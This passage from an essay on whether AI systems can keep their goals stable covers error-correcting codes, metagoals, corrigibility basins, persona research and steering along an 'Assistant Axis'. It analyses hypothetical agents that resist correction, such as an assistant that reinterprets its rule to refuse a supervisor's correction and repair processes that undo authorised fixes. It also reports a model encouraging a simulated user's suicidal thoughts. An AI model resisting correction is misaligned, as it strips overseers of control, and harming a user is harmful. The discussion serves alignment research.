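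A result still can't be more reliable than the one component that delivers it, so von Neumann sent every signal along a bundle of many lines and took the value on the overwhelming majority of them as the signal. Each computing step can roughly double the share of wrong lines, so he added a "restoring organ" after each one. It splits every line into three, shuffles them, and takes majority votes of three lines at a time. If the restoring components work properly, a bundle with 20 percent of its lines wrong comes out with about 10 percent wrong, and a second pass leaves 3 percent. A bundle with 60 percent wrong comes out with 65 percent wrong. The restoring organ therefore gives the bundle two attractors, all lines right and all lines wrong, and the boundary between their basins is at half the lines wrong.

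The shuffling is essential because three lines split from the same source always carry the same value, even when it is wrong, so a vote among them would correct nothing. Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, but acknowledged that a realistic account would let their failures depend on each other.

### Continuous values and the grid code

Von Neumann's components carry ones and zeros, but an artificial neuron's output can take any value in a range, and a little noise slightly changes every output. In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network built entirely from noisy neurons can still compute as reliably as desired.

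Repetition works poorly here. If each copy of a number has a typical error of σ, the average of N copies has a typical error of σ/√N, so making the number 1,000 times more accurate takes a million copies. By comparison, going from five copies of a bit to seven makes a failed vote almost 30 times rarer in the earlier example. Every copy of the number is slightly wrong, so there is no correct majority, and averaging only cancels some of the error. The average also looks like a legitimate value, so no later step can recognise and remove the error that remains.

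Zlokapa and colleagues used a code that neuroscientists had found in the brains of mammals. Each grid cell fires whenever an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. A group of cells with the same spacing indicates where the animal is within a repeating pattern, but not which repeat it is in. Because different groups have different spacings, their combined activity identifies a single place.

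Remainders illustrate the principle. A code can represent each position from 0 to 34 by its remainders on division by 5, 7, 9 and 11, so position 23 becomes 3, 2, 5, 1. Only 35 of the 3,465 possible combinations represent a position, which leaves ample room to correct errors. If noise changes the third remainder from 5 to 7, position 23 still matches three of the four remainders, and no other position can match more than two.

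In the neural version, noise shifts every reading a little, so the decoder scores each candidate position by how closely it agrees with all M readings. The score at the correct position grows in proportion to M because the agreements add up, while at any other position they mostly cancel and leave a score of around √M. With enough readings, the correct position has clearly the highest score, and the network encodes it afresh. If the decoding is correct, this removes all the noise that had built up. The procedure depends on the represented quantity being limited to a fixed list of allowed positions, even though the neurons themselves are continuous.

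The number of readings needed grows with the logarithm of the reliability required, so going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it, but it grows exponentially with the variance of the noise. Zlokapa and colleagues also allowed connections to fail at random. They proved that if the noise and the failure rate are both below their thresholds, a network of faulty neurons can carry out any logical computation with as few errors as desired, with a modest increase in the number of neurons.

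Mammals have about ten grid spacings, each repeated across thousands of cells. In simulations with ten spacings and 3,000 repetitions, the thresholds were a noise level of about 1.4 and a failure rate of about 70 percent. Measurements of biological neurons suggest a noise level of about 0.5 and a failure rate of about 50 percent, well within the reliable region. Only experiments can establish whether brains compute this way.

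*Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, an earlier version of the paper, measures the effect of rounding by comparing two noisy versions of a simple logic gate whose signals should be −1 or 1. One rounds its inputs to the nearer value before computing, and the other applies a smooth formula to the raw inputs. The gate that rounds can compute reliably at noise levels up to about 0.74, compared with 0.34 for the one that uses the smooth formula.

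These results favor discrete representations under random noise, but they concern faults in a network whose weights are fixed. The researchers chose the weights that encode and decode each value, and the noise in each neuron is independent of the noise in the others. Continual training would change those weights. If it changed the encoding so that one value received another's code, the network would transmit the wrong value as reliably as it had the right one.

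### The case for preserving goals digitally

Ordinary computers already have error rates so low that most need little extra protection. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) builds on this to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years or longer without losing any information.

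They first consider what to store, and argue that written rules leave too much out. For example, nobody can determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas created by modern technology, because they recorded too few of their views. A digital mind could hold much more. Before storing it, its makers could spend a long time discussing with it how their principles apply to unusual cases, and later generations could start it up and ask for its judgement on new ones.

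Such a mind would be a very large file, so the theorems about codes would apply to it directly. Efficient codes would protect the file in storage. While it runs, several machines could perform each stage of the computation and pass on the most common result. The total number of operations has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the original computation to keep the error rate constant. Both methods assume discrete data and roughly independent errors. A meteor that destroys a computer affects all its bits at once, and no code inside that computer can help, so the plan also includes copies in many distant places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then erase the stored values.

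That argument is strong for files, but Forethought recognises that error correction guarantees only correct storage and execution, and does not prevent "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust how it thinks. Those adjustments may alter its goals unless the goals are cleanly separate from everything else it knows. They may also alter the concepts in which the goals are expressed, as when a system revises its view of who counts as a person.

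For the programming assistant that gradually became more compliant, error-correcting memory in its servers would preserve every update exactly, including the ones that weakened its refusals. The memory would detect no error, because each new weight would match the value the training program had calculated.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, which could remove drift that is effectively random. But if the systems had all learned from similar users, they would tend to drift the same way, and the vote would confirm the change. Other proposals include resetting systems to tested earlier versions and, at the extreme, halting philosophical and technological progress so that the old values never have to be applied to a new kind of case. The essay points out that complete stagnation would require little continual learning, so this remedy avoids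 drift largely by giving up the learning. It judges that an institution could more likely than not eliminate its internal sources of drift, but treats this as less certain than the preservation of information.

### What a code would need from a learned goal

Storing a goal in digital form is not enough to protect it. Hamming's code can locate an error because only 16 of its 128 possible blocks are valid. A model's weights are also digital, but every combination of values is a valid network. If an update makes a model slightly more likely to help with a dangerous request, the new weights are as valid as the old ones, so a check on the numbers alone can't detect the change.

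Engineers also choose codewords that lie far apart. *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes* describes a network designed to have exponentially many stable states and to act as its own decoder, whereas an ordinary Hopfield network can store arbitrary patterns, but only in numbers proportional to its size. Nobody designs a language model's dispositions to lie far apart. There may be no gap between always refusing a request and nearly always refusing it, in which case a decoder would have no distinct state to restore.

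**Roughly independent errors.** Suppose a model kept honesty in five separate circuits, all of which influenced its answers. If dishonest answers lowered the loss, training would compute every circuit's update from that same loss and could push all five toward dishonesty in a single step. These errors would be correlated, much like those from the power surge and unlike occasional random flips. Extra circuits would help against accidental damage to a few weights, but would do little against an update that changed them all.

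An error-correcting code can correct a shared push if each step is small and repair is frequent. Suppose the codewords lie one unit apart and every update moves the goal 0.01 units in the same direction. Rounding to the nearest codeword after each update returns the goal exactly to its original setting, however long the push continues. If rounding happens only once every 60 updates, the goal has moved 0.6 units by then, so it rounds to the next codeword instead. Each later repair moves it one codeword further.

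A system retrained every five hours, the fastest pace reported for Cursor's coding model, would go through about 1,750 updates a year. An error-correcting mechanism would have to detect and reverse small changes in the system's goals often enough to keep up with these updates, while preserving new skills that involve many of the same weights. A decoder that restored the old weights would protect the goals but also erase everything the system had learned since.

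**Error-correcting codes assume a fixed decoder.** The components in von Neumann's circuits misfire, but nothing rewires them. In a neural network, the decoder would consist of weights, which further training could change. Even a strict majority vote inside the network would not solve this. A small change to one of five unanimous copies doesn't affect the outcome of the vote, so the training loss would produce no gradient on the copies. Training could still change the later layers that act on the outcome, and the model could then behave as if it had a different goal while the copies still held the original.

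Decoders that adapt may be useful when the noise changes. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many decoders for quantum computers assume noise that is fixed or changes slowly, and suggests borrowing from neural circuits, which adjust as conditions change. But when a goal is under steady pressure to change, a decoder that learns from recent data could come to treat the drifted goal as correct.

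Developers could avoid this by keeping both the decoder and a reference copy outside the model, where training can't change them. Ordinary codes would then preserve the reference copy almost indefinitely. But the copy affects the learning system only if someone or something compares the two and changes the system back.

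## Agents that repair their own goals

An agent could supply its own restoring force by comparing itself with a reference copy and correcting any drift. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to try something like this, because an agent that loses a goal is unlikely to achieve it.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent with a goal ranks its possible actions by how well they serve that goal. One of those actions is rewriting its own software, which affects everything the agent does afterwards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture based on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it values now. The agent therefore has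 reason to prevent the change, even if nobody programmed it to care about stability.

An agent can act on that reason only if it knows what its goal is and can foresee how a change would affect it. Omohundro expects capable agents to study themselves in detail before altering anything. If their designers had left a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, they would state it explicitly so that later versions kept serving it.

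Agents sometimes have reason to change their own goals. An agent might save storage space by deleting part of a goal that it never expects to use, or deter attackers by adopting a desire for revenge, even if acting on it would be harmful to the agent. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that agents might make bargains under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. An agent that couldn't resist steady pressure might therefore give up its goals piece by piece, and each concession could be reasonable when judged by its remaining goals.

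The argument also assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goal. Suppose an agent values paperclips and makes ten a day. If it switches its goal to cakes tonight, it will bake 50 tomorrow instead of making paperclips. Judged by its current goal, keeping that goal yields 20 paperclips over the two days and switching yields 10, so the agent keeps it. An agent that scored each day by the goal it had that day would count 20 for keeping and 60 for switching, so it would switch.

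Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality alone settles whether an agent will preserve its goals. They argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. A critic in an online discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't press it, she stops painting on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it.

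The dispute matters little in practice, because Southan and colleagues don't predict that agents will drop their goals. One of them agreed in the discussion that AI systems might plausibly preserve their goals for other reasons, such as being built to judge the future by their present values. Researchers have also reported language models acting to keep their values during training. But if systems preserve their goals for reasons like these, whether a particular system does so depends on how its developers built and trained it, and can't be inferred from its intelligence alone.

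An agent may have strong reasons to protect its goals but no opportunity to do so. The programming assistant that users gradually trained to comply never chose to modify itself. To restore its original goals, it would have had to notice the change afterwards, using a standard that the same updates hadn't altered, and have a way to reverse it.

### A brake on change

One way to give an agent such a standard would be to make part of it unchangeable. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Ben Goertzel (2024) doubts that this would hold for systems at or above the human level, because their adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and the systems might persuade or bribe people to change the fixed parts. He instead proposes a metagoal, a goal about how the agent's other goals may change.

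Let G(t) be the agent's goals at time t, and let d measure how much two sets of goals differ. Over each interval of length N, the metagoal requires

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)),

where c is less than 1. Each change must therefore be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed factor. If the first change is 1 unit and c is 0.8, the second must be less than 0.8, the third less than 0.64, and all the changes together add up to less than 5 units. The goals settle down, but they may do so almost 5 units from where they started, and the rule does nothing to bring them back. It works as a brake, whereas the light switch has a spring.

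Goertzel also makes a stronger, mathematical argument. He represents the agent's behaviour over a period as a probability distribution, and suggests that following the metagoal would, on average, bring two copies with different starting distributions closer together. A process that does this for every pair of starting points has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting point.

That would be a restoring force, but it could not preserve the goals the developers had trained in. An agent that started out honest and one that started out deceitful would end up with the same goals. A system needs at least two attractors for its final goal to depend on its initial one. Goertzel lists the existence of several attractors as one of seven ways the argument could fail.

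The metagoal could also fail because the chosen measure of distance might not capture some way in which the goals are changing. Noise could increase differences faster than the metagoal reduces them, and later self-modifications could bypass it. Even when the metagoal works, random events keep disturbing the goals, so they settle into a small, persistent "tremor". Goertzel describes the proofs as rough sketches without full rigour.

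A second family of metagoals lets goals keep changing but limits how fast they change. This gives supervisors time to react, but it doesn't limit how far a goal can drift, because a goal that moves at most 0.01 units per interval can still move 100 units in 10,000 intervals.

### Goals that regrow

In July 2026, Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* proposed a restoring force more directly. It begins with a thought experiment in which someone takes an AI system that appears to value honesty and deletes the sentence stating that value. If the value existed only as a line in a prompt, nothing restores it. A person's honesty is harder to delete because it also exists in habits, relationships and memories of the consequences of past lies.

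Goertzel distinguishes three ways a system can have a goal. A goal is stored if the system contains a sentence expressing it. It is stable if the system can't move away from it by deliberately modifying itself. The system possesses the goal if its ordinary processes, such as reasoning and memory consolidation, rebuild a roughly equivalent goal after damage, and the rebuilt goal controls behaviour again. A possessed goal is therefore an attractor, and the processes that rebuild it provide the restoring force.

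To make this measurable, Goertzel imagines a number for how far the system is from securely possessing the goal. The number is zero when the goal is fully connected to the rest of the system and controls what the system does. The system counts as possessing the goal if ordinary operation keeps lowering the number and damage raises it only in proportion to the size of the damage. Mathematicians use the term Lyapunov function for a quantity that falls as a system settles, such as the energy of a Hopfield network.

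The second condition rules out any point at which slightly more damage makes recovery impossible. In the example of the ball and two valleys, the hilltop between them is such a point. A discrete attractor can therefore satisfy the condition only for disturbances that stay within its basin.

Goertzel plans to build all this into Hyperon, a software framework for artificial general intelligence that stores knowledge as a graph of linked items. Each core value would have its own region of the graph, containing its statement, the memories that support it and the links through which it affects decisions. If the statement disappeared, a repair rule would derive it again from the memories. If the statement lost its links to decisions, another rule would reconnect it. The dial would show the number of missing and disconnected items. Because the items are discrete, repair could return the dial to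 exactly zero, which a continuous process might only approach.

The rules could run in different orders, depending on which items survived. Developers can check mechanically whether every order produces the same value. If two orders produce different values from the same damage, the system never held one definite value.

Researchers would copy the system into a sandbox and damage the value by deleting its statement, erasing some of its memories or cutting its links. They would then plot recovery time against the amount of damage to measure what Goertzel calls the value's regenerative depth, which is how much damage of each kind it can recover from. They could test the measurement by using it to predict recovery from types of damage left out of the experiment.

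Goertzel regards the mathematics as done and the experiments as the next step. The theorems show that having a goal is equivalent to having a suitable dial, and give the conditions under which total drift stays bounded. As of July 2026, no one had measured regenerative depth, even for a single value in a single agent, so it was unknown whether real systems meet those conditions.

### When repair keeps up with damage

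To protect a value, a system needs both repair and a checkpoint for deliberate changes, according to Goertzel's analysis. Without repair, forgetting and tampering wear the value away at a steady rate, even if the checkpoint is perfect. A single large enough self-modification can destroy the value if there is no checkpoint, even with perfect repair. When changes, damage and repair happen together, the outcome depends on whether each period of repair reverses more drift than the next round of changes and damage adds.

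Repair can limit drift if it grows with the drift. Suppose the dial starts at zero, and in every cycle damage adds 1 unit, then repair removes 20 percent of the dial's distance from zero. As with the restoring force in the earlier arithmetic, repair grows until it balances the damage. At 4 units, damage would raise the distance to 5 and repair would remove 1, so the distance after repair never exceeds 4.

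Now suppose repair can remove at most 0.8 units per cycle. The cap makes no difference for the first seven cycles, because 20 percent of the total is still less than 0.8. From the eighth cycle on, damage adds 1 unit and repair removes only 0.8, so the distance grows by 0.2 per cycle without limit.

| Cycles completed | Distance if repair removes 20 percent | Distance if repair is also capped at 0.8 |
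|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.76 |
| 20 | 3.95 | 5.76 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 21.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 201.76 |

An evaluation that ended after seven cycles would find no difference between a system that will keep its goal indefinitely and one that will certainly lose it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to cause greater damage and check whether repair speeds up to match it.

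A cap on repair is the more realistic assumption for most systems, because repair takes computing time that the agent could use for its work. In Hyperon, processes compete for a limited supply of attention, so an adversary could destroy a value by keeping attention from the process that repairs it. Goertzel therefore wants the system to guarantee repair a minimum share of resources.

With more time for repair, an agent can tolerate larger changes. If two rounds of repair follow each round of damage, the agent can take 2 units of damage at a time and stay below about 3.6 after repair. But the basin has to be wide enough for the peaks, which approach 5 units just before each repair in the original uncapped model.

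The model treats all damage as movement away from the goal, so the limit of 4 holds even against a steady push. But this assumes that the push doesn't change the repair process. Further training might rewrite the memories that a value regrows from until they support a different value. The rules would then rebuild the new value, just as the five-unit network restored the revised pattern after learning it twice.

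### A basin around correctability

An agent could avoid relying on its own memories if its goal referred to a standard outside itself. That is one attraction of corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the standard argument that corrigibility also has a broad basin of attraction, which Wei Dai quotes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*

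Christiano argues that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences would persist or grow. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want its understanding of them to improve. Many slightly wrong starting points would therefore lead to the same good result, so developers would only have to start close enough.

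An agent can be almost perfectly obedient in practice and still lie outside the basin. Suppose an agent follows every instruction except an instruction to delete its research notes. It might obey for years, but if its developers tried to remove the exception, it would have reason to stop them, because a corrected version would be willing to delete the notes. The argument holds only for agents whose remaining flaws don't give them a reason to resist repair.

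Wei Dai objects that the overseers' preferences may be distorted too. Overseers may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or misjudge which new experiences and self-modifications are safe. An agent that faithfully serves them would then help preserve their errors. The combined system of people and AI could arrive at good values only if human values had a broad basin of attraction of their own. But developers might then need corrigibility less, since an AI that learned human values directly, with slight errors, could also improve.

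According to one reply, the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. A careful system might check its own reasoning for mistakes, and by the same repair condition, it would improve if it removed them faster than it introduced new ones. According to another reply, corrigibility is worthwhile because it can avoid locking in wrong preferences early. Wei Dai answers that overseers who dislike being challenged could lock in their own preferences anyway, whereas developers might be able to inspect the preferences a value-learning system had acquired.

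A further comment raises the possibility of several stable outcomes. Because people and AI systems influence one another, each step of change could seem reasonable to the people living at the time, yet the steps could still lead to a state that people today would reject. That state would be stable because nobody living in it would want to correct it.

### When learning changes the standard

Representation drift can change the concept an agent uses to check itself. Suppose an assistant tests every change to itself against the rule "do what my supervisor wants". It then learns from psychology that people under pressure often ask for things they later regret. It starts to distinguish what the supervisor says from what the supervisor really wants, which usually makes it more helpful. But when the supervisor orders a correction that the assistant considers a mistake, it may conclude that the supervisor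 really wants it to refuse. The assistant still passes its own test because the wording of the rule is the same and only its interpretation of "wants" has changed.

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of self-modification, in which a system revises the criterion it uses to judge its own changes. The revision is "blind" if the system's representation of the criterion does not help cause it. The assistant's revision could easily be blind, since it was a by-product of studying psychology. An agent that strongly wants to keep its goals can still miss such a change, because it cannot know in advance how a new idea will affect its concepts.

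Defenders of self-correction reply that keeping one's goals stable is a skill, and that more intelligent agents should be better at it. For example, an adult could avoid pressing buttons they knew would scramble their mind, but a toddler could not. This argument is plausible for dangers an agent can anticipate, but an agent might become capable of serious harm before it became good enough at protecting its goals.

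Flaws can also be present from the start but have no effect until conditions change. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) compares AI development to building an ocean-going ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there without learning how the ship will cope with a storm after ten years of wear. Developers test an AI system before it has learned much on the job or thought about how to improve itself. A habit that looked like honesty in testing might disappear once the system examined its habits and decided which ones to keep. Training against the bad behaviour developers see may remove the evidence of a flaw without fixing its cause.

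Gillen thinks corrigibility would help little with such flaws, because the agent is as uncertain as its developers about how it will behave under new conditions. Herd, who had been more optimistic about the basin, largely agreed in a reply. Another commenter suggested a middle ground, in which the agent notices an emerging problem and reports it while it still wants to. Gillen accepts that this could work for gradual changes, such as a slow shift in how much the agent thinks its overseer knows. But many changes of mind are faster, and an agent may settle a question about one of its own habits as soon as it thinks about it.

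A frozen earlier version of the agent that could veto changes would avoid some of these difficulties, because later learning couldn't alter its concepts. But it would also lack what the current version had learned since, so it might reject sound revisions as well as harmful ones.

### The problem of warrant

At 18, Goertzel expected never to have children because they would interfere with a research career. He now has five children and still has a research career. A mind that restored its earlier goals reliably enough would have prevented this change too. Goertzel accepts that goals should evolve and wants to prevent only accidental or careless changes, but repair can't distinguish between the two. As a reader pointed out in a comment on Goertzel's essay, the dial registers any movement away from the current goal, whether it is damage or a justified revision. The checkpoint compares the size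 of a change with the system's capacity for repair, so it can't determine whether the change is warranted.

The problem is most serious when developers discover that they trained the agent to have the wrong goal. Suppose they shift the goal by 10 units in a single correction, and the agent then undoes 20 percent of whatever shift remains in every cycle. After ten cycles, only about 1 unit of the correction is left, because the mechanism that protects the goal from drift also reverses deliberate changes.

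An agent that began protecting its goals partway through training would also preserve any unintended dispositions it had already learned, and these are likely enough to matter. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander expects the first dangerous AI to be trained in phases, first to predict text, then to answer questions, and then to act in the world. Each phase could leave behind dispositions that nobody intended.

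Repair is even harder when an agent has several values. Another reader of Goertzel's essay observed that restoring one value may damage others, especially if the system has limited resources. For example, an agent may have become less tactful while learning to be more candid. Restoring its tact could then make it less candid, so the agent would need to decide which value had priority, and it couldn't do that from the repair rules alone.

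Developers could mark their own corrections as authorised, so that the agent accepts them and moves its reference point. How well this separates legitimate changes from accidents depends on how reliable the authorisation is. Anyone who obtained the credentials could install a new goal, which the repair process would then preserve. Authorised people can also be wrong. In the discussion of Gillen's essay, a commenter describes a Christian who takes every doubt to a pastor and leaves with the doubt removed. The pastor would consider this a successful repair, but someone who thinks Christianity is false would think it keeps the Christian from the truth.

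An older conception of corrigibility, which Gillen attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, tries to build the doubt into the agent. The agent would understand that its goals and reasoning may be flawed, and so would not resist correction. Its designers would have to ensure that this doubt survived as the agent became justifiably confident about many other things. Gillen thinks it's easy to write a toy model with a belief that no evidence can change, but that giving a realistic general-purpose reasoner such a belief would be an impressive achievement.

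## Whether language models hold values as separate states

The designers of attractor networks and error-correcting codes chose the separate states in advance. Nobody chose such states for a language model's values, so if they exist, training must have produced them as a by-product. Researchers have started to look for them by measuring activations and putting models under pressure. All of this work uses models with fixed weights, so it can't show that a value would survive further training. But if models don't hold values as separate states even when their weights are fixed, there is little basis for the comparison with digital memory.

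### Reading a trait as a direction

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 3.1 model), and every layer adds its output to these numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in space. To locate a trait, they prompt the model to show it and then to suppress it, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in that space.

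Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers, and average (4, 2) when it answers honestly and (1, −2) when it lies. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure honesty in a new activation of (2, 1), we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The honest average scores 4 and the dishonest one −1, so the new activation's score is three fifths of the way from dishonest to honest. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. Adding the direction once raises the score by 1, and adding half of it raises the score by 0.5.

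The reading can therefore take any value, and steering often has gradual effects too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model's preference between two tasks while it played six different characters. As the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the average probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), traits typically peaked at moderate steering strengths and then faded as the answers became less coherent, whereas a trait that worked like a switch would have stayed on once the steering passed the switching point.

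Gradual readings don't rule out attractors, since the ball in the landscape with two valleys could also be at any position. Averages can also hide sudden changes. If every choice between tasks flipped abruptly but at a different steering strength, the average over many choices would still rise smoothly.

A direction also does not have to represent one fixed value. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* applied the same preference direction to open-ended questions, and this appeared to make an evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. The direction seems to track whatever the current character prefers, so it could stay the same while the preferences changed completely.

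### Personas as regions

A rival hypothesis is that a model holds its values together, as part of a persona. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines a persona as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, and proposes that each persona occupies its own region of activation space. Such a region is a basin if the model's activations tend to end up there and resist leaving. Small movements within the region would be like changes of mood, and only a move to another region would change the model's values. A model could then hold discrete sets of values even though each trait varies by degree.

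Beckmann and Butlin suggest three such regions. One belongs to the helpful assistant that developers train for, and another to an evil persona that models can adopt after training on narrowly harmful data. The third belongs to a character they call Aura, which claims to be conscious and can emerge when a user keeps asking a model about its inner life. They are most confident about the assistant, because the model leaves that region only under pressure from the conversation. But a state that varies continuously would also stay where it is until something pushes it. In their main example, the model moved steadily toward Aura as the user pressed it, whereas a model switching between discrete states would have resisted at first and then moved suddenly.

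Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment in which they gave Qwen 3 32B the transcript of a conversation that had already reached Aura. They left the transcript unchanged but shifted the stored activations from the model's own earlier answers by about 15 percent along the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. When they asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model always called itself a "language model". Over 12 further questions, the average Aura score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

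The model therefore rebuilds its persona for each answer partly from the activations stored during earlier ones. This feedback could hold a persona in place, much as the units of a Hopfield network sustain one another's states. But a modest edit changed the persona even though the transcript still favoured Aura, so any basin of attraction around Aura can't have been very deep. Testing whether a basin existed at all would have required continuing the conversation long enough to see whether Aura came back.

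Personas may not be fully separate either. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a second network to break the activations of Gemma 3 4B into simpler components, many of which have a recognisable effect on the text. When the model played a dog, a factory robot, a janitor or an English teacher, it kept a core of components associated with the assistant. The characters diverged from that core gradually across layers. Characters in stories the model wrote lacked the core, so playing a role seems more like adding to the assistant than replacing it.

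Danilov and colleagues also found an immersive mode, in which the model speaks from inside a role or story instead of as a detached assistant. A user's strong emotions sometimes triggered it even when nobody had asked for a role. Gemma switched into the mode immediately, but Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Whether language models hold values as separate states may therefore depend on the model.

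### What clustering can show

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) compared a 609-word Russian document that sets out an AI agent's drives, way of reasoning and memory with seven paraphrases of it and with seven documents of similar length and structure about other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Llama 3.1 8B read each document once, and Vasilenko averaged its activations over all the tokens at three depths.

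The versions of the original document formed a tight cluster. At the deepest of the three layers, two versions were on average 0.0070 apart, compared with 0.0221 for a version and a document about another agent. The effect sizes in that model and in Gemma 2 9B were about 1.8 to 1.9 (Cohen's d, where 0.8 counts as large).

Paraphrases would cluster even without an attractor, because they express the same ideas and so produce similar average activations. Vasilenko found that paraphrases of a financial analyst's document also formed a cluster, and describes the main result as a claim about geometry, not about movement toward a fixed point. Vasilenko didn't disturb the activations to see whether they would return.

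The cluster also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the activations at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. With those activations, the average distance at the first of the three layers was 0.234 between versions and 0.238 between agents. A five-sentence summary of the document moved closer to the centre of the cluster from layer to layer, as it would if the cluster were an attractor, but so did random excerpts. Even at the deepest layer, the summary was about ten times as far from the centre as the full versions were from one another.

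### How conversations move the default assistant

Conversations offer a better test because researchers can observe a model changing during them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models each play 275 characters, from evaluators to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average character to the model's default behaviour. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it resembles that default.

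Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The readings stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing tasks but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on where the previous answer fell. This doesn't fit very well with either a gradual state that adds up the effects of messages, since the message should then predict the movement, or a discrete state, since its position should depend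 on where it was before.

| | What a message determines | If two copies in different states receive the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmer | how far the model moves | they stay equally far apart |
| Switch | whether the model crosses to another state | they can remain in different states |
| Weathervane | where the model ends up | they end up in the same place |

The comparison isn't exact, because a user's messages depend on the conversation so far. The edited Aura conversation also shows that a model's earlier answers matter. Researchers could separate these influences by sending identical messages to copies of a model that start from different personas.

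Lu and colleagues interpret one of the conversations as a return to an attractor. Qwen 3 32B began it by playing a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its reading returned to the assistant's range. Its behaviour recovered less completely, as it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs but still helped in the other half. Such requests also keep models near the assistant in their other conversations, so the user's requests alone may have pushed the model back.

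A model that returned along this axis would not necessarily regain a particular value. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant on it, but a model playing a demon gives harmful answers more often than one playing an angel.

Lu and colleagues also supplied a restoring force from outside the model. Whenever the reading falls below a fixed minimum, their method adds just enough of the direction to bring it back to that minimum. With a minimum of 3, the activation (2, 1) in the earlier example would become (2.6, 1.8). Applying this to several layers at every token reduced harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

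Such frequent correction works even against a steady push. But it relies on a reference copy, since the researchers calculated the direction and the minimum for one fixed set of weights. If later training changed what the direction represents, the correction would hold the model to the wrong standard.

### Do long conversations settle down?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors didn't accumulate as a conversation went on, though uncorrected errors might be expected to. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for increasingly informal changes. Over eight turns, the difference between each model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 fluctuated around a steady level. In a second task, where the models played customers with a fixed goal, two reminders of the goal reduced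 the average difference by about 6 to 12 percent.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the steady level as an equilibrium with a restoring force. As evidence, they fitted a line relating the change at each turn to the current difference D:

change in D = a + bD.

A negative b means that large differences tend to shrink. Without reminders, they found values of b from about −1.0 to −1.4.

Any series of independent readings would also give a b of about −1, even with nothing pulling them back toward the middle. In repeated rolls of a die, for example, the roll after a six is on average 2.5 lower, and the roll after a one is on average 2.5 higher. Eight turns also provide only seven changes, and in a series that short, even a random walk tends to produce a negative b. The results suggest that drift didn't grow out of control within eight turns, but they don't establish a restoring force. They also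 concern format and task instructions, which Dongre and colleagues distinguish from a model's values.

### Agents under pressure

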